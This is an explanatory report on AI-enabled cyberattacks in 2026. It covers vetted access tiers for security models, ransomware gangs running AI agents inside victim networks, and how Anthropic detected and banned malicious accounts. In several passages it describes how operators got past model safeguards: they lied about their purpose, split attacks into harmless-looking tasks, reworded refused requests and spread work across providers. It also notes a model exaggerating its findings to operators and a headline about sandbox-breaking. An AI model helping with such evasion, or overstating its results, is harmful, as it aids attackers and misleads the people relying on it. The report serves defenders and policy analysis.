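The patches on the dashboard have only been released, and users still have to install them. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, the security groups Cloud Security Alliance, SANS Institute and OWASP warned that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

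Restricting the model does not stop others from finding the same flaws. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found that several flaws listed in Anthropic's records seemed to have been patched before Anthropic reported them. Another firm had found one of these, in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. If other defenders can find these flaws independently, attackers presumably can too.

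### Trusted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that it began with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership for organisations. The programme, now called Daybreak Access, has two tiers, Blue for ordinary defensive work and Red for work that includes building exploits. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers that its programme for vetted users has had since October 6. Members of Project Glasswing are moving to the highest tier.

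| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a physical security key | Fewer refusals for defensive work on several general models, but not on GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval with stronger verification and access controls | Fewer refusals on Astra, and models trained for security work |
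| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Incident response, malware analysis and confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of professional testing, and staff background checks | Authorised attack tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review together with the US government | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |

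OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers differ greatly in how much they help with advanced requests, such as linking several exploits together. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of these requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work and available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue access makes much of a security team's daily work easier, but it provides almost none of the help that most concerns OpenAI.

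Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though heavy demand has slowed Red Team decisions. A testing firm may have to show certificates, past reports or credit for publicly known discoveries. OpenAI does not guarantee access to anyone, even paying customers. Approved users must turn on the reduced refusals themselves and may not pass their access on to their own customers.

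Besides checking identities, both companies monitor use and ban certain activities outright, because a user who passes an identity check could still misuse their access later. They also require strong account security, presumably because a criminal who stole an approved account would get its permissions.

The usual safeguards can seriously hinder defenders without approval. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many faced high refusal rates across frontier models, as did the people investigating an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face.

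### One model with two sets of safeguards

In April, Anthropic said it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. On June 2 it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards. A week later it launched one such model to the public as Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) quotes an Anthropic manager who called the launch deliberately conservative and accepted that it would block some legitimate security work. Anthropic seems to have blocked both good and bad uses because it had not yet solved the problem of telling them apart.

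The current arrangement dates from November 9. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the April price for Mythos Preview.

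*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block high-risk tasks, such as writing exploits or running penetration tests (authorised practice attacks), and that the user gets an answer from the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are as strong as before. The drop alone can't establish that, since either a more precise filter or a weaker one would block fewer requests.

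Business customers can also use Mythos indirectly, without joining the vetting programme. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting a user steer the model directly. A product such as Claude Security instead runs the model in the background and returns only its findings and suggested fixes.

The new arrangement is far more useful to the public than the April one, but it relies more on classifiers. In April, an attacker who wanted Mythos Preview had to steal it or get in through an approved organisation. Now a public service runs on the same model that vetted users get, and an attacker who got past Fable's safeguards could use that model's abilities. Even Anthropic's less restricted product line has caught up with earlier Mythos models. In a test of how many of 1,829 published vulnerabilities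 models could rediscover, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 89.6% for Mythos 5.2.

### The case for giving defenders access first

An attacker can exploit a flaw until someone fixes it, and the software's maker can fix it for every user at once. By this argument, giving the model first to the makers of widely used software should protect far more people than the number of organisations on the list suggests.

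The restriction is also temporary, since Anthropic and OpenAI both expect other developers to build models with the same abilities. It is meant only to give defenders time to prepare. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, because they can check new code before releasing it, but think attackers could gain in the short run if developers release models carelessly.

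Carlini and colleagues support this with the history of fuzzers, tools that feed a program large amounts of random input to make it crash. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. The comparison is good evidence that a tool for finding flaws can eventually favour defenders, but weaker evidence for restricting such a tool, because the modern fuzzers they praise are available to everybody.

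The argument depends most on whether defenders can turn a head start into installed patches. The usual schedule of 90 days plus 45 days is about four and a half months, so even a short head start could be enough for a flaw reported at the beginning and fixed on time. The backlog shows that open-source projects often can't keep to that schedule. More people to review and repair code would probably help them more than earlier access to a better model. Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion, and said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

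### Who benefits and who chooses

Critics can fairly object that the first partners included some of the richest companies in the world, which already had large security teams. Anthropic replies that everyone depends on these companies' software. That is true of Windows and Chrome, but updating them doesn't help a small water company whose problem is its own badly configured network.

Both developers have since put more money into helping smaller defenders. Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security in August. OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), starting with groups such as water and electricity suppliers, local governments and community banks. It reported 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces at the time. The sums are large, but much of the support consists of the companies' own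 services, and a credit is of limited use to a utility with nobody to act on the results.

Another complaint is about who decides on access. Axios called the two companies "kingmakers" and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Published criteria have made the process fairer, and applicants rejected by Anthropic can reapply after seven days. But Anthropic can still narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

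Governments also have some say in who gets access. According to Anthropic, the US government ordered it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. The government later lifted the controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations that the government had approved. The decision is therefore not Anthropic's alone, but that does little to reassure a foreign hospital or power company. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from government and business might eventually be better suited to such work.

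### Whether the danger was marketing

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) noted that "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes" accompanied the announcement. OpenAI set a precedent when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model. The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Mythos* that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that OpenAI had acted on a general worry, whereas Anthropic could point to specific exploits.

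There was little public evidence at first. VulnCheck searched the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and found 40 entries that credited Anthropic's researchers, but only one that explicitly credited Project Glasswing. That count was bound to be low while most findings were still secret. By November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 230 CVE records.

The better evidence comes from tests that Anthropic did not run. Mythos Preview stood out on both AISI's simulated company network and ExploitBench. Anthropic supported ExploitBench's development, so that test is not entirely independent, but AISI is a government body. Mozilla's 271 fixes are also hard to dismiss as publicity. Anthropic surely benefited commercially from the announcement, and the model overrated the severity of many flaws, but its hacking ability was real.

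### Testing the forecast of 6 to 12 months

On June 2, 2026, Anthropic predicted that within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

Within weeks of the April announcement, a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had roughly matched Mythos Preview on AISI's tests. According to Epoch AI, a research group, some sceptics argue that GPT-5.5 was about as capable on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This counts against the most alarming predictions. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards, so its launch is weak evidence of what would happen if anyone could run such a model freely.

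Other companies followed well before December. OpenAI delayed Astra in August because of its hacking ability, and AISI has since found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic was therefore right that rivals would catch up and, if anything, expected the first of them too late. It is less certain that "many" companies have caught up, because these results come from only two.

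## The Aur0ra ransomware group: what criminals do with AI agents

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview to keep its hacking ability away from attackers, but criminals could already do a lot with weaker models. In the spring of 2026, the operators of Aur0ra, a Russian-speaking ransomware group, broke into companies and then used AI agents to move through their networks. The agents ran on publicly available commercial models.

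Ransomware groups often work like a franchise. Administrators maintain the program that encrypts victims' files and run a leak site, where the group names victims and threatens to publish their data. Affiliates carry out the attacks and share the ransom with the administrators. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) reports that Aur0ra's affiliates keep 54% to 79% of the ransom, depending on the victim.

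### What investigators recovered

Three security companies have published evidence about Aur0ra, which some spell "Aurora". In late August, Sophos recovered files from the group's use of Cursor, SpaceX's commercial coding agent. It also obtained some of the instructions the operators typed to the agents in Russian, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*.

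CloudSEK (2026) found an affiliate's working directory on a server that required no password. It contained the affiliate's tools, command history and chats with Cursor, along with stolen credentials and the encryption program. The link to Aur0ra is solid because the ransom note inside the program matched the group's published note character for character, and four of the organisations in the directory later appeared on the leak site.

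The third company, Gambit Security, published its study on the same day as CloudSEK. The Hacker News called the two analyses independent, but Markovic reports that both seem to come from the same open directory. If so, the two companies studied the same records, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate sources.

### What the agents did and what people did

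The operators gave an agent an objective and a way into the victim's network, such as a login for the VPN that employees use to connect from outside. The agent then mapped the network, worked out which rights each account had, and searched shared folders, documents and backups for passwords. It moved from machine to machine with little further direction. In some networks, agents gained control of the domain, the central directory that manages a company's accounts and computers.

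These are the middle stages of an intrusion. People still broke in at the beginning and deployed the ransomware at the end. In one case that the security firm Black Hills Information Security investigated, the attackers tried to get in by flooding staff with email, then phoning them and posing as the IT help desk.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (2026), an account of Gambit's study, reports that the operators gave the agent varying amounts of direction. Sometimes they just asked a question, such as what rights a user had. At other times they named a tool or gave the agent a plan to follow. They also corrected it, as when one operator told an agent to drop a conspicuous method and try quieter ones. People may still be useful for evading detection, since in Irregular's tests even GPT-6 Astra was much worse at that than at breaking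 in.

Gambit documented the agents' use against ten victims between April 8 and May 26. Most commands did not achieve their objective on the first attempt. Some worked after several revisions, but others never did, and the operator got only a report of what the agent had tried.

Gambit's report mentions Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in these attacks. That model could reliably complete only short tasks in AISI's tests, so its frequent failures are unsurprising, and newer models would probably fail less. The operators still kept using it for about seven weeks. An agent that fails most of the time can be useful if it is easy to try again.

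Sophos found that the attackers used Cursor's own model, Composer, and models from Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi. They used Anthropic's models almost exclusively at first and added the others later. Sophos suggests that they may have made this change as they moved from building tools to carrying out intrusions. They can't have kept Anthropic's models strictly for building tools, because Gambit found the group using Claude Sonnet inside victims' networks as early as April.

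The operators lied to the models about their purpose to get past the safeguards. A provider that notices such misuse can ban the account, but this group could use models from four developers through a single tool. Moonshot also publishes the weights of some Kimi models, so a criminal can run those even after being banned.

Sophos is highly confident that the group also used AI to test whether its tools could get past endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches computers for suspicious behaviour. The group then gave its associates similar technology for their attacks.

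*AI Security 2026* (Sophos, 2026) describes an operation that Sophos found in a customer's network in May 2026. Around a dozen AI agents wrote malware and tested it against three security products, with each agent on its own virtual machine. They produced nearly 80 modules and more than 70 techniques for avoiding detection. Sophos estimates that the agents reduced weeks of manual work to days. The operator later used the results to steal data and deploy ransomware.

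### How many victims

Counts of Aur0ra's victims range from three to 33 because they measure different things. The table also includes a Reuters count cited in OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks*.

| What the figure covers | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Victims whose networks agents took control of and whom the group later named | 3 | Sophos, in Markovic |
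| Confirmed breaches of companies | At least 7 | Reuters, in OODA Loop |
| Victims against whom operators used Cursor's agent, April 8 to May 26 | 10 | Gambit, in Infosecurity Magazine |
| Organisations that one affiliate compromised, April to July | More than 20 | CloudSEK |
| Those of the affiliate's victims where it got deep access | 17 | CloudSEK |
| All victims in a public tracker of leak sites, late August | 33 | The Hacker News |

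The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. The 33 cover everything the group claimed, with or without AI. Gambit also found eight more targets in six countries, but attributes them to an Aur0ra operator with only medium confidence.

The three victims in the first row are the strongest evidence that agents contributed to extortion, but the operators might have succeeded even in those cases without AI. The affiliate in CloudSEK's records had written some of its own tools and followed the same routine in each network. CloudSEK says the affiliate was planning attacks with Cursor in the final weeks of the period, although Gambit dates the first use of agents to April. AI may therefore have contributed little to some of the twenty-odd compromises.

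### Other groups that use agents

Investigators published three more cases in the autumn of 2026, and in all of them people seem to have kept the main decisions.

The largest set of records comes from affiliates of two groups, INC and The Gentlemen. The security company SOCRadar found a server with 8,257 messages from 133 sessions with an AI agent. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that the affiliates targeted an estimated 62 organisations. That figure counts targets rather than successful attacks.

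A person wrote the instructions for each victim and reviewed every step, and the agent carried out the steps using commercial models. AI also kept records of victims, stolen passwords and progress. The models sometimes refused, and the operator then reworded the request instead of switching models.

An affiliate of another group, Rhysida, whose server CloudSEK also found, worked in much the same way. The operator chose the targets and approved sensitive actions, while the agent explored the targets and built tools, according to IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026). The agent was supposed to get the operator's approval before trying stolen passwords.

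The operator also kept handover files that recorded, for each new session, what the agent had learned in the last one, what access it had and which rules applied. Without them, an agent that starts each session with no memory of the last would lose track of an attack that lasts for weeks.

The evidence is weaker in the third case, an attack on schools in the UK by an affiliate of the 3AM group. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes how the security company Bitdefender inferred AI use from the attacker's behaviour. On September 13, the attacker ran a command and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. The attacker made a small change to it after another 49 seconds, then completely rewrote it for a different tool 47 seconds after that. A person would normally need longer for the rewrite than for the small change.

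Bitdefender found that each of nine retries came 40 to 101 seconds after the previous attempt, however much the attacker had changed, while moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu thinks a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries. Some commands also contained mistakes typical of a model that writes from memory instead of checking the manual.

This is a reasonable inference, but an attacker with several versions of a script ready could also switch between them quickly. Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's machine, so it couldn't identify a model or rule out that a person was copying text between a chatbot and the school's network.

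### Attacks with less supervision

People did much less in another attack, known as Jadepuffer. According to the security company NCC Group, a language model directed the attack on July 1, from the first compromise through to extortion. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) reports that people chose the target and set up the infrastructure. UC Today's *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered* recounts that early reports called the attack fully autonomous, and that the security company Sysdig later had to qualify that description.

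A campaign against online shops was more autonomous, although it stole payment card details rather than using ransomware. In *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, Sela (2026) reconstructed the campaign for Gambit from the operator's server. Between September 10 and 15, the operator launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. Agents did almost all the work unattended. They took at least 600,000 unexpired card details from two companies and put card-stealing code on the websites of five.

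So the close supervision in the ransomware cases is probably not technically necessary. An affiliate has good reason to be careful with a valuable victim, since one mistake can alert the company before the affiliate has encrypted anything. Someone who steals card numbers from hundreds of shops has less reason to be careful, because losing access to a few of them matters little.

Unsupervised agents can also do damage that nobody intended. In at least one of the shop attacks, an agent's clean-up routine destroyed the victim's data. A ransomware gang would not want that, because a victim has less reason to pay for files that no longer exist. The victim may also end up worse off than after an attack by a competent criminal.

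### The ways in are still familiar

Most of the Rhysida affiliate's many attempts failed. It scanned hundreds of thousands of British internet addresses for one known flaw, with no confirmed success. It built an exploit for another flaw but never found a target for it. It also tried repeatedly to guess passwords but got no working logins.

The attacks that worked were much simpler. Some VPNs did not require a second factor, such as a code from a phone, so they accepted passwords from earlier leaks. A forestry company had left the default administrator password on an internal system. The worst damage came through one unpatched flaw in the affected organisations' copies of Metabase, a data analysis program. The affiliate used it to reach databases that held identity, tax and bank records at an Asian logistics company.

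SOCRadar found the same thing in the INC and Gentlemen case. The affiliates exploited known flaws in remote-access products, but reused passwords helped them most. At one victim, a single password opened the VPN, the servers, the backups and the security software. The Aur0ra affiliate had collected exploit code for at least a dozen vulnerabilities, most of it copied unchanged from what researchers had published. In the 3AM case, apart from the encryption program, the attacker mostly used tools that come with Windows, and Baciu found nothing new in the rest.

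These were common ways to break in before criminals had such agents. Of the incidents that the security company Rapid7 (2026) handled in 2025, 43.9% began with a valid account without multi-factor authentication, and 24.6% began with an exploited vulnerability.

Defenders already know what to do. Sophos still recommends prompt patching, a second login factor that phishing can't defeat, and attention to security alerts. When the Rhysida affiliate tried an employee's password at a Brazilian court, the request for a second factor blocked the login. But the group listed the court as a victim a month later, and the court confirmed a leak of files. CloudSEK has high confidence that this affiliate was the most likely source of the breach, so the second factor was evidently not enough to protect the court.

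Correct security advice won't protect organisations that have failed to follow it for twenty years. An AI agent can check every old password and forgotten server it finds, which a person would find tedious. Small mistakes that attackers used to overlook are therefore becoming more dangerous, even though they are not a new kind of weakness.

Installing patches doesn't stop zero-day exploits, because no patch exists yet. In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had a zero-day exploit, which it believes they developed with AI. Their plan to use it probably failed. One case is little evidence of how common this is, but criminals need only one exploit that works, and the case is consistent with Mythos Preview's results from April.

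### Speed, number of targets and skill

AI has made parts of these attacks faster. Sophos measured this in malware testing, and in the attacks on shops, agents that got in usually needed less than a day and often only a few hours. Defenders therefore have less time between the first alarm and the loss of data, and a company that waits until Monday to read Saturday's security alerts may be too late.

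It has also made each additional target cheap. Sela estimates the cost of the shop attacks at about $25 per company. If this covers every attempt, including those that failed, then each compromised company cost roughly

105 × $25 / 27 ≈ $97

An affiliate in another case paid even less. *Compromised GitLab credentials* describes how this attacker gave an agent stolen logins for GitLab, a service that stores companies' program code. The agent, which ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adapted its scripts to each victim at a cost of $0.40 to $4.00 in tokens. The affiliate stole data without encrypting anything and had AI compile files of damaging material to pressure victims.

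These figures leave out servers, stolen passwords and the criminals' own time. Even so, costs this low change which victims are worth attacking. A gang that needs a week of an expert's time for each victim will prefer large companies. If each additional attack costs a few dollars, a dental practice that might pay $5,000 is worth attacking too.

These cases give less support to the claim that AI lets unskilled people carry out such attacks. Sophos concludes that AI can reduce the technical ability an attack requires, which is plausible since Anthropic's untrained engineers got a working exploit from Mythos Preview. But the Aur0ra affiliate kept a private collection of its own tools, and the Rhysida affiliate had built its own system for controlling infected machines. Both were experienced criminals who used agents to get more done. Novices may be doing the same on a smaller scale, but these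 records contain no examples.

### How much the cases can prove

Most of these cases came to light because criminals left their own servers open, so investigators know most about careless gangs. A more careful group could be using better models and hiding it well, or using hardly any AI. The records show how some ransomware groups use agents, but not how common agents are among such groups.

The investigators also sell protection against attacks, and a story about AI attracts more customers than one about a reused password. The description of Jadepuffer changed, which shows why the first headline shouldn't be taken literally. But several of these companies also published details that make AI look less impressive, such as Gambit's finding that most commands failed. These details are some of the most believable parts of their reports because the companies had no commercial reason to include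 them.

The chat logs, stolen files and matching ransom notes are strong evidence, but investigators' conclusions about who was behind them are less certain. Hunt.io, another security company, assessed that a Chinese-speaking crew was using infrastructure that overlaps with the Rhysida affiliate's. CloudSEK attributes the activity to a Russian speaker, based on the handover notes and the copies of Rhysida's program on the server.

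Surveys cover many more organisations, but their answers are less reliable. Semperis, a security company, asked victims and reported a figure of 84% for the use of AI in ransomware attacks, but victims are badly placed to know. Bitdefender investigated the 3AM attack in detail and still could not say for certain how the attacker had used AI, and a company busy restoring its files will usually know less.

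A Bitdefender survey asked a different question and got a lower figure. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Target Majority of Organizations, Study Finds* (2026) summarises the survey, in which 59% of organisations reported AI-assisted social engineering (tricking people rather than machines) in the past year. Some respondents were probably guessing, because a well-written phishing email looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Both surveys are better evidence of what organisations fear than of what attackers did.

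### Whether total harm has risen

If agents make attacks faster and cheaper, the number of victims should eventually rise, and there are signs that it has. NCC Group counted 894 new victims on leak sites in July 2026, 22% more than in June and the highest monthly total so far that year. In November, IntelFusions reported that ransomware had reached a record level, with small gangs claiming most of the victims. This is roughly what we would expect if AI helped small groups do the work of large ones.

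But AI can't explain a 22% rise in one month unless criminals suddenly started using much more of it in July. Monthly totals also jump when one group publishes many victims at once. A sustained rise over several quarters would be better evidence of AI's effect, though it could also have other causes.

Check Point Research counted about 332 victims on The Gentlemen's leak site in the first five months of 2026, which made it the second most active ransomware group among those that publish their victims. An affiliate connected with the group used AI agents extensively, but AI may not be the only reason for the group's growth. Security Affairs' *Infostealers, AI, and a 90% Affiliate Cut Fuel The Gentlemen group’s Rise* cites a report that also points to a steady supply of stolen passwords, a rival's leaked playbook and a generous share for affiliates, who can keep 90% of a ransom and so have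 a reason to leave a group that pays 60%.

Leak sites are also a poor measure of harm. Groups use them to pressure victims, so those who pay quickly may never appear. Only about one in five victims in CloudSEK's Aur0ra records had appeared on the leak site. Counting listed victims also gives a small firm that lost a day's work the same weight as a hospital that had to turn patients away.

Payments come closer to measuring the damage. CloudSEK and TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, identified two confirmed payments by Aur0ra's victims and two more that were probably ransoms. One wallet that the affiliate had given a victim held 7 bitcoin, which CloudSEK thinks came from several victims. These findings confirm that the group made money, but not whether agents increased its income. Investigators could test that by comparing what the same affiliates earned before and after they began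 using agents. To measure the damage, they would also need to count what victims spent on recovery, which often has little to do with the size of the ransom.

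## 832 banned accounts: what a model provider can see and stop

Investigators learned about Aur0ra from a server that a criminal had left open. The provider of a closed-weight model has another source of evidence, its users' requests. It can sometimes see an attack before the victim does and cut off the attacker's access. But it sees only the part of the attack that involves its own model, and it often can't tell what happened to the victim.

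### From alert to ban

Classifiers block some requests immediately and flag suspicious accounts. Human investigators then examine these accounts, look for others run by the same people and try to work out what those people are doing. The provider can ban the accounts, warn likely victims and adjust its classifiers. It can also give other companies and governments indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses that help defenders recognise the same attacker.

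Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an early case in which a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data and demand ransoms. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this type of activity and shared indicators with partners.

An attacker can spread an operation over many requests that each look harmless, so a provider needs records of earlier messages as well as the latest one. This is partly why Anthropic applies its 30-day data retention to the public Fable 5 as well as to Mythos models.

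Most bans involve no such investigation. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for reasons including misuse and living in a country it doesn't serve (Anthropic, 2026). Some of those bans were mistakes. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals.

### How Anthropic chose and scored the accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They picked accounts with enough detail to classify what the user had done, so the sample probably favours heavy users of Claude over people who asked a question or two. It is also tiny compared with the 1.45 million accounts that Anthropic banned for all reasons in the second half of 2025 alone.

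The team wrote a summary of each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations. An account can appear in several rows of the table.

| What the user sought help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
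| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Moving from machine to machine in a network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Most of these people wanted help preparing an attack, and few used Claude to move through a victim's network. The Aur0ra operators used agents to do that. Timing may partly explain the difference, since the study ended in March 2026 and Aur0ra's first documented use of agents was in April. Aur0ra's operators also reached Claude through Cursor, so Anthropic may have seen Cursor as the customer rather than the criminals using it.

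Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together points for how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the whole score zero. With addition, someone who has built working malware but not yet used it on anyone still gets a substantial score. The score ranks cases by how much attention they deserve and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

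In the first six months of the study, 33.5% of accounts scored medium or higher. In the second six months, 56.1% did. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards riskier uses, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. How much better would it have to be? Comparing the odds in the two periods gives

(56.1 / 43.9) / (33.5 / 66.5) ≈ 2.5

So if attackers had not changed, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching and documenting the riskier accounts, relative to the low-risk ones. That is a large improvement for one year, though not impossible for a company that was building new classifiers for these users.

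Claude also improved during the year, which could raise the part of the score that measures the model's contribution even if users' requests stayed the same. The requests changed much less than the scores. Searches for accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, and requests for help building attack tools fell by 12%. Attackers probably became more dangerous, but the jump from 33% to 56% is a poor measure of the change.

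### Why skill became a poor guide to danger

Investigators used to judge an attacker partly by technical skill, because only skilled people could carry an attack through all its stages. In the 832 accounts, skill had a correlation of just 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounts for roughly 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the other components.

The number of techniques was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. The median user used 16, which five years earlier might have suggested a well-funded group. What users did with the model was more informative. The 54 who used it to move through networks averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

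This is probably because the model now supplies much of the skill. Someone who doesn't understand a company's account system can tell an agent to find the administrator's password and let it work out the details. Guru and colleagues expect the software that attackers build around a model to matter more in future, because it lets the model carry out one stage after another without further instructions.

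But the weak correlation comes partly from how they measured risk. The score counts how much the model helped, and experts need less help. The sample also includes only people Anthropic caught and banned. Amateurs who did nothing alarming were less likely to be included, which makes amateurs as a group look more dangerous than they are. The finding is a good reason to take clumsy attackers seriously, but it doesn't show that expertise no longer matters. The ransomware affiliates whose files investigators recovered were experienced, and an expert with an agent can probably still do more damage than a beginner with the same one.

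### The espionage campaign of 2025

Guru and colleagues describe only one attacker as reaching the maximum score of 100, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. It used about 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users used at least as many. Anthropic noticed the group's activity in mid-September 2025 and began an investigation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the attackers got into "a handful" of them.

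People chose the targets and built a system that gave separate tasks to many Claude Code agents. The agents explored the targets' networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data they found. They kept notes so that an operator could resume an attack after a break. People approved the first exploit, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of which data to take. Anthropic estimates that each attack needed perhaps four to six of these decisions and that the model did 80% to 90% of the work.

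In two of Anthropic's examples, the human operator contributed between about 1% and 14% of the total time. In the first, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the second, the model spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

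However, Anthropic's estimate of 80% to 90% is a reasonable measure of labour but would be a misleading measure of control. Anthropic based it on the pace, number and pattern of requests, so an hour of routine scanning counts for far more than the minute in which someone decides to attack a ministry.

Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators hid the purpose of the work, so each task looked legitimate on its own. A safeguard that judged single requests had little evidence of misuse. The scale and persistence of the activity eventually exposed the operators. At its peak, the system made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.

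Over the following ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Banning a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network, and by then the group had already stolen data. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams.

The model's mistakes slowed the attackers down. It exaggerated its findings, reported passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

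### What outside experts doubted

Several experts thought Anthropic had overstated the model's independence. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa described the campaign as a hybrid in which people supervised the critical decisions, and thought ordinary scripts could achieve similar efficiency. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science, found much of the account plausible but probably exaggerated, and noted that state groups had automated parts of their work for years. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but found it worrying that the model had largely coordinated them.

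The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who objected that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise. Without them, other companies couldn't search their own systems for the same intruders. Anthropic shared information privately with partners and affected organisations, but it named no victims, so the public had to rely on Anthropic's own account for most of the story.

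The doubts about the exact percentage seem justified. There is now much less doubt that a model can do most of the work in an intrusion, because Gambit later used the operator's server to reconstruct the attacks on online shops and found that agents had worked almost unattended.

### More cases in September 2026

Anthropic's next large report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out on September 10, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and this time it includes indicators of compromise. The attackers range from a state espionage group to a single activist.

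A Russian-speaking operator spied on Ukrainian and other European government bodies and on makers of drone parts. AI agents monitored whether security products had detected the operator's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Each new detection rule used to give defenders some time, because the attacker had to redesign the malware by hand. Automation could nearly eliminate that delay.

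A group in China attacked about fifty organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates, one of whom had been an intern at a security company. The group also had agents search security products and network devices for unknown flaws around the clock. One of these searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

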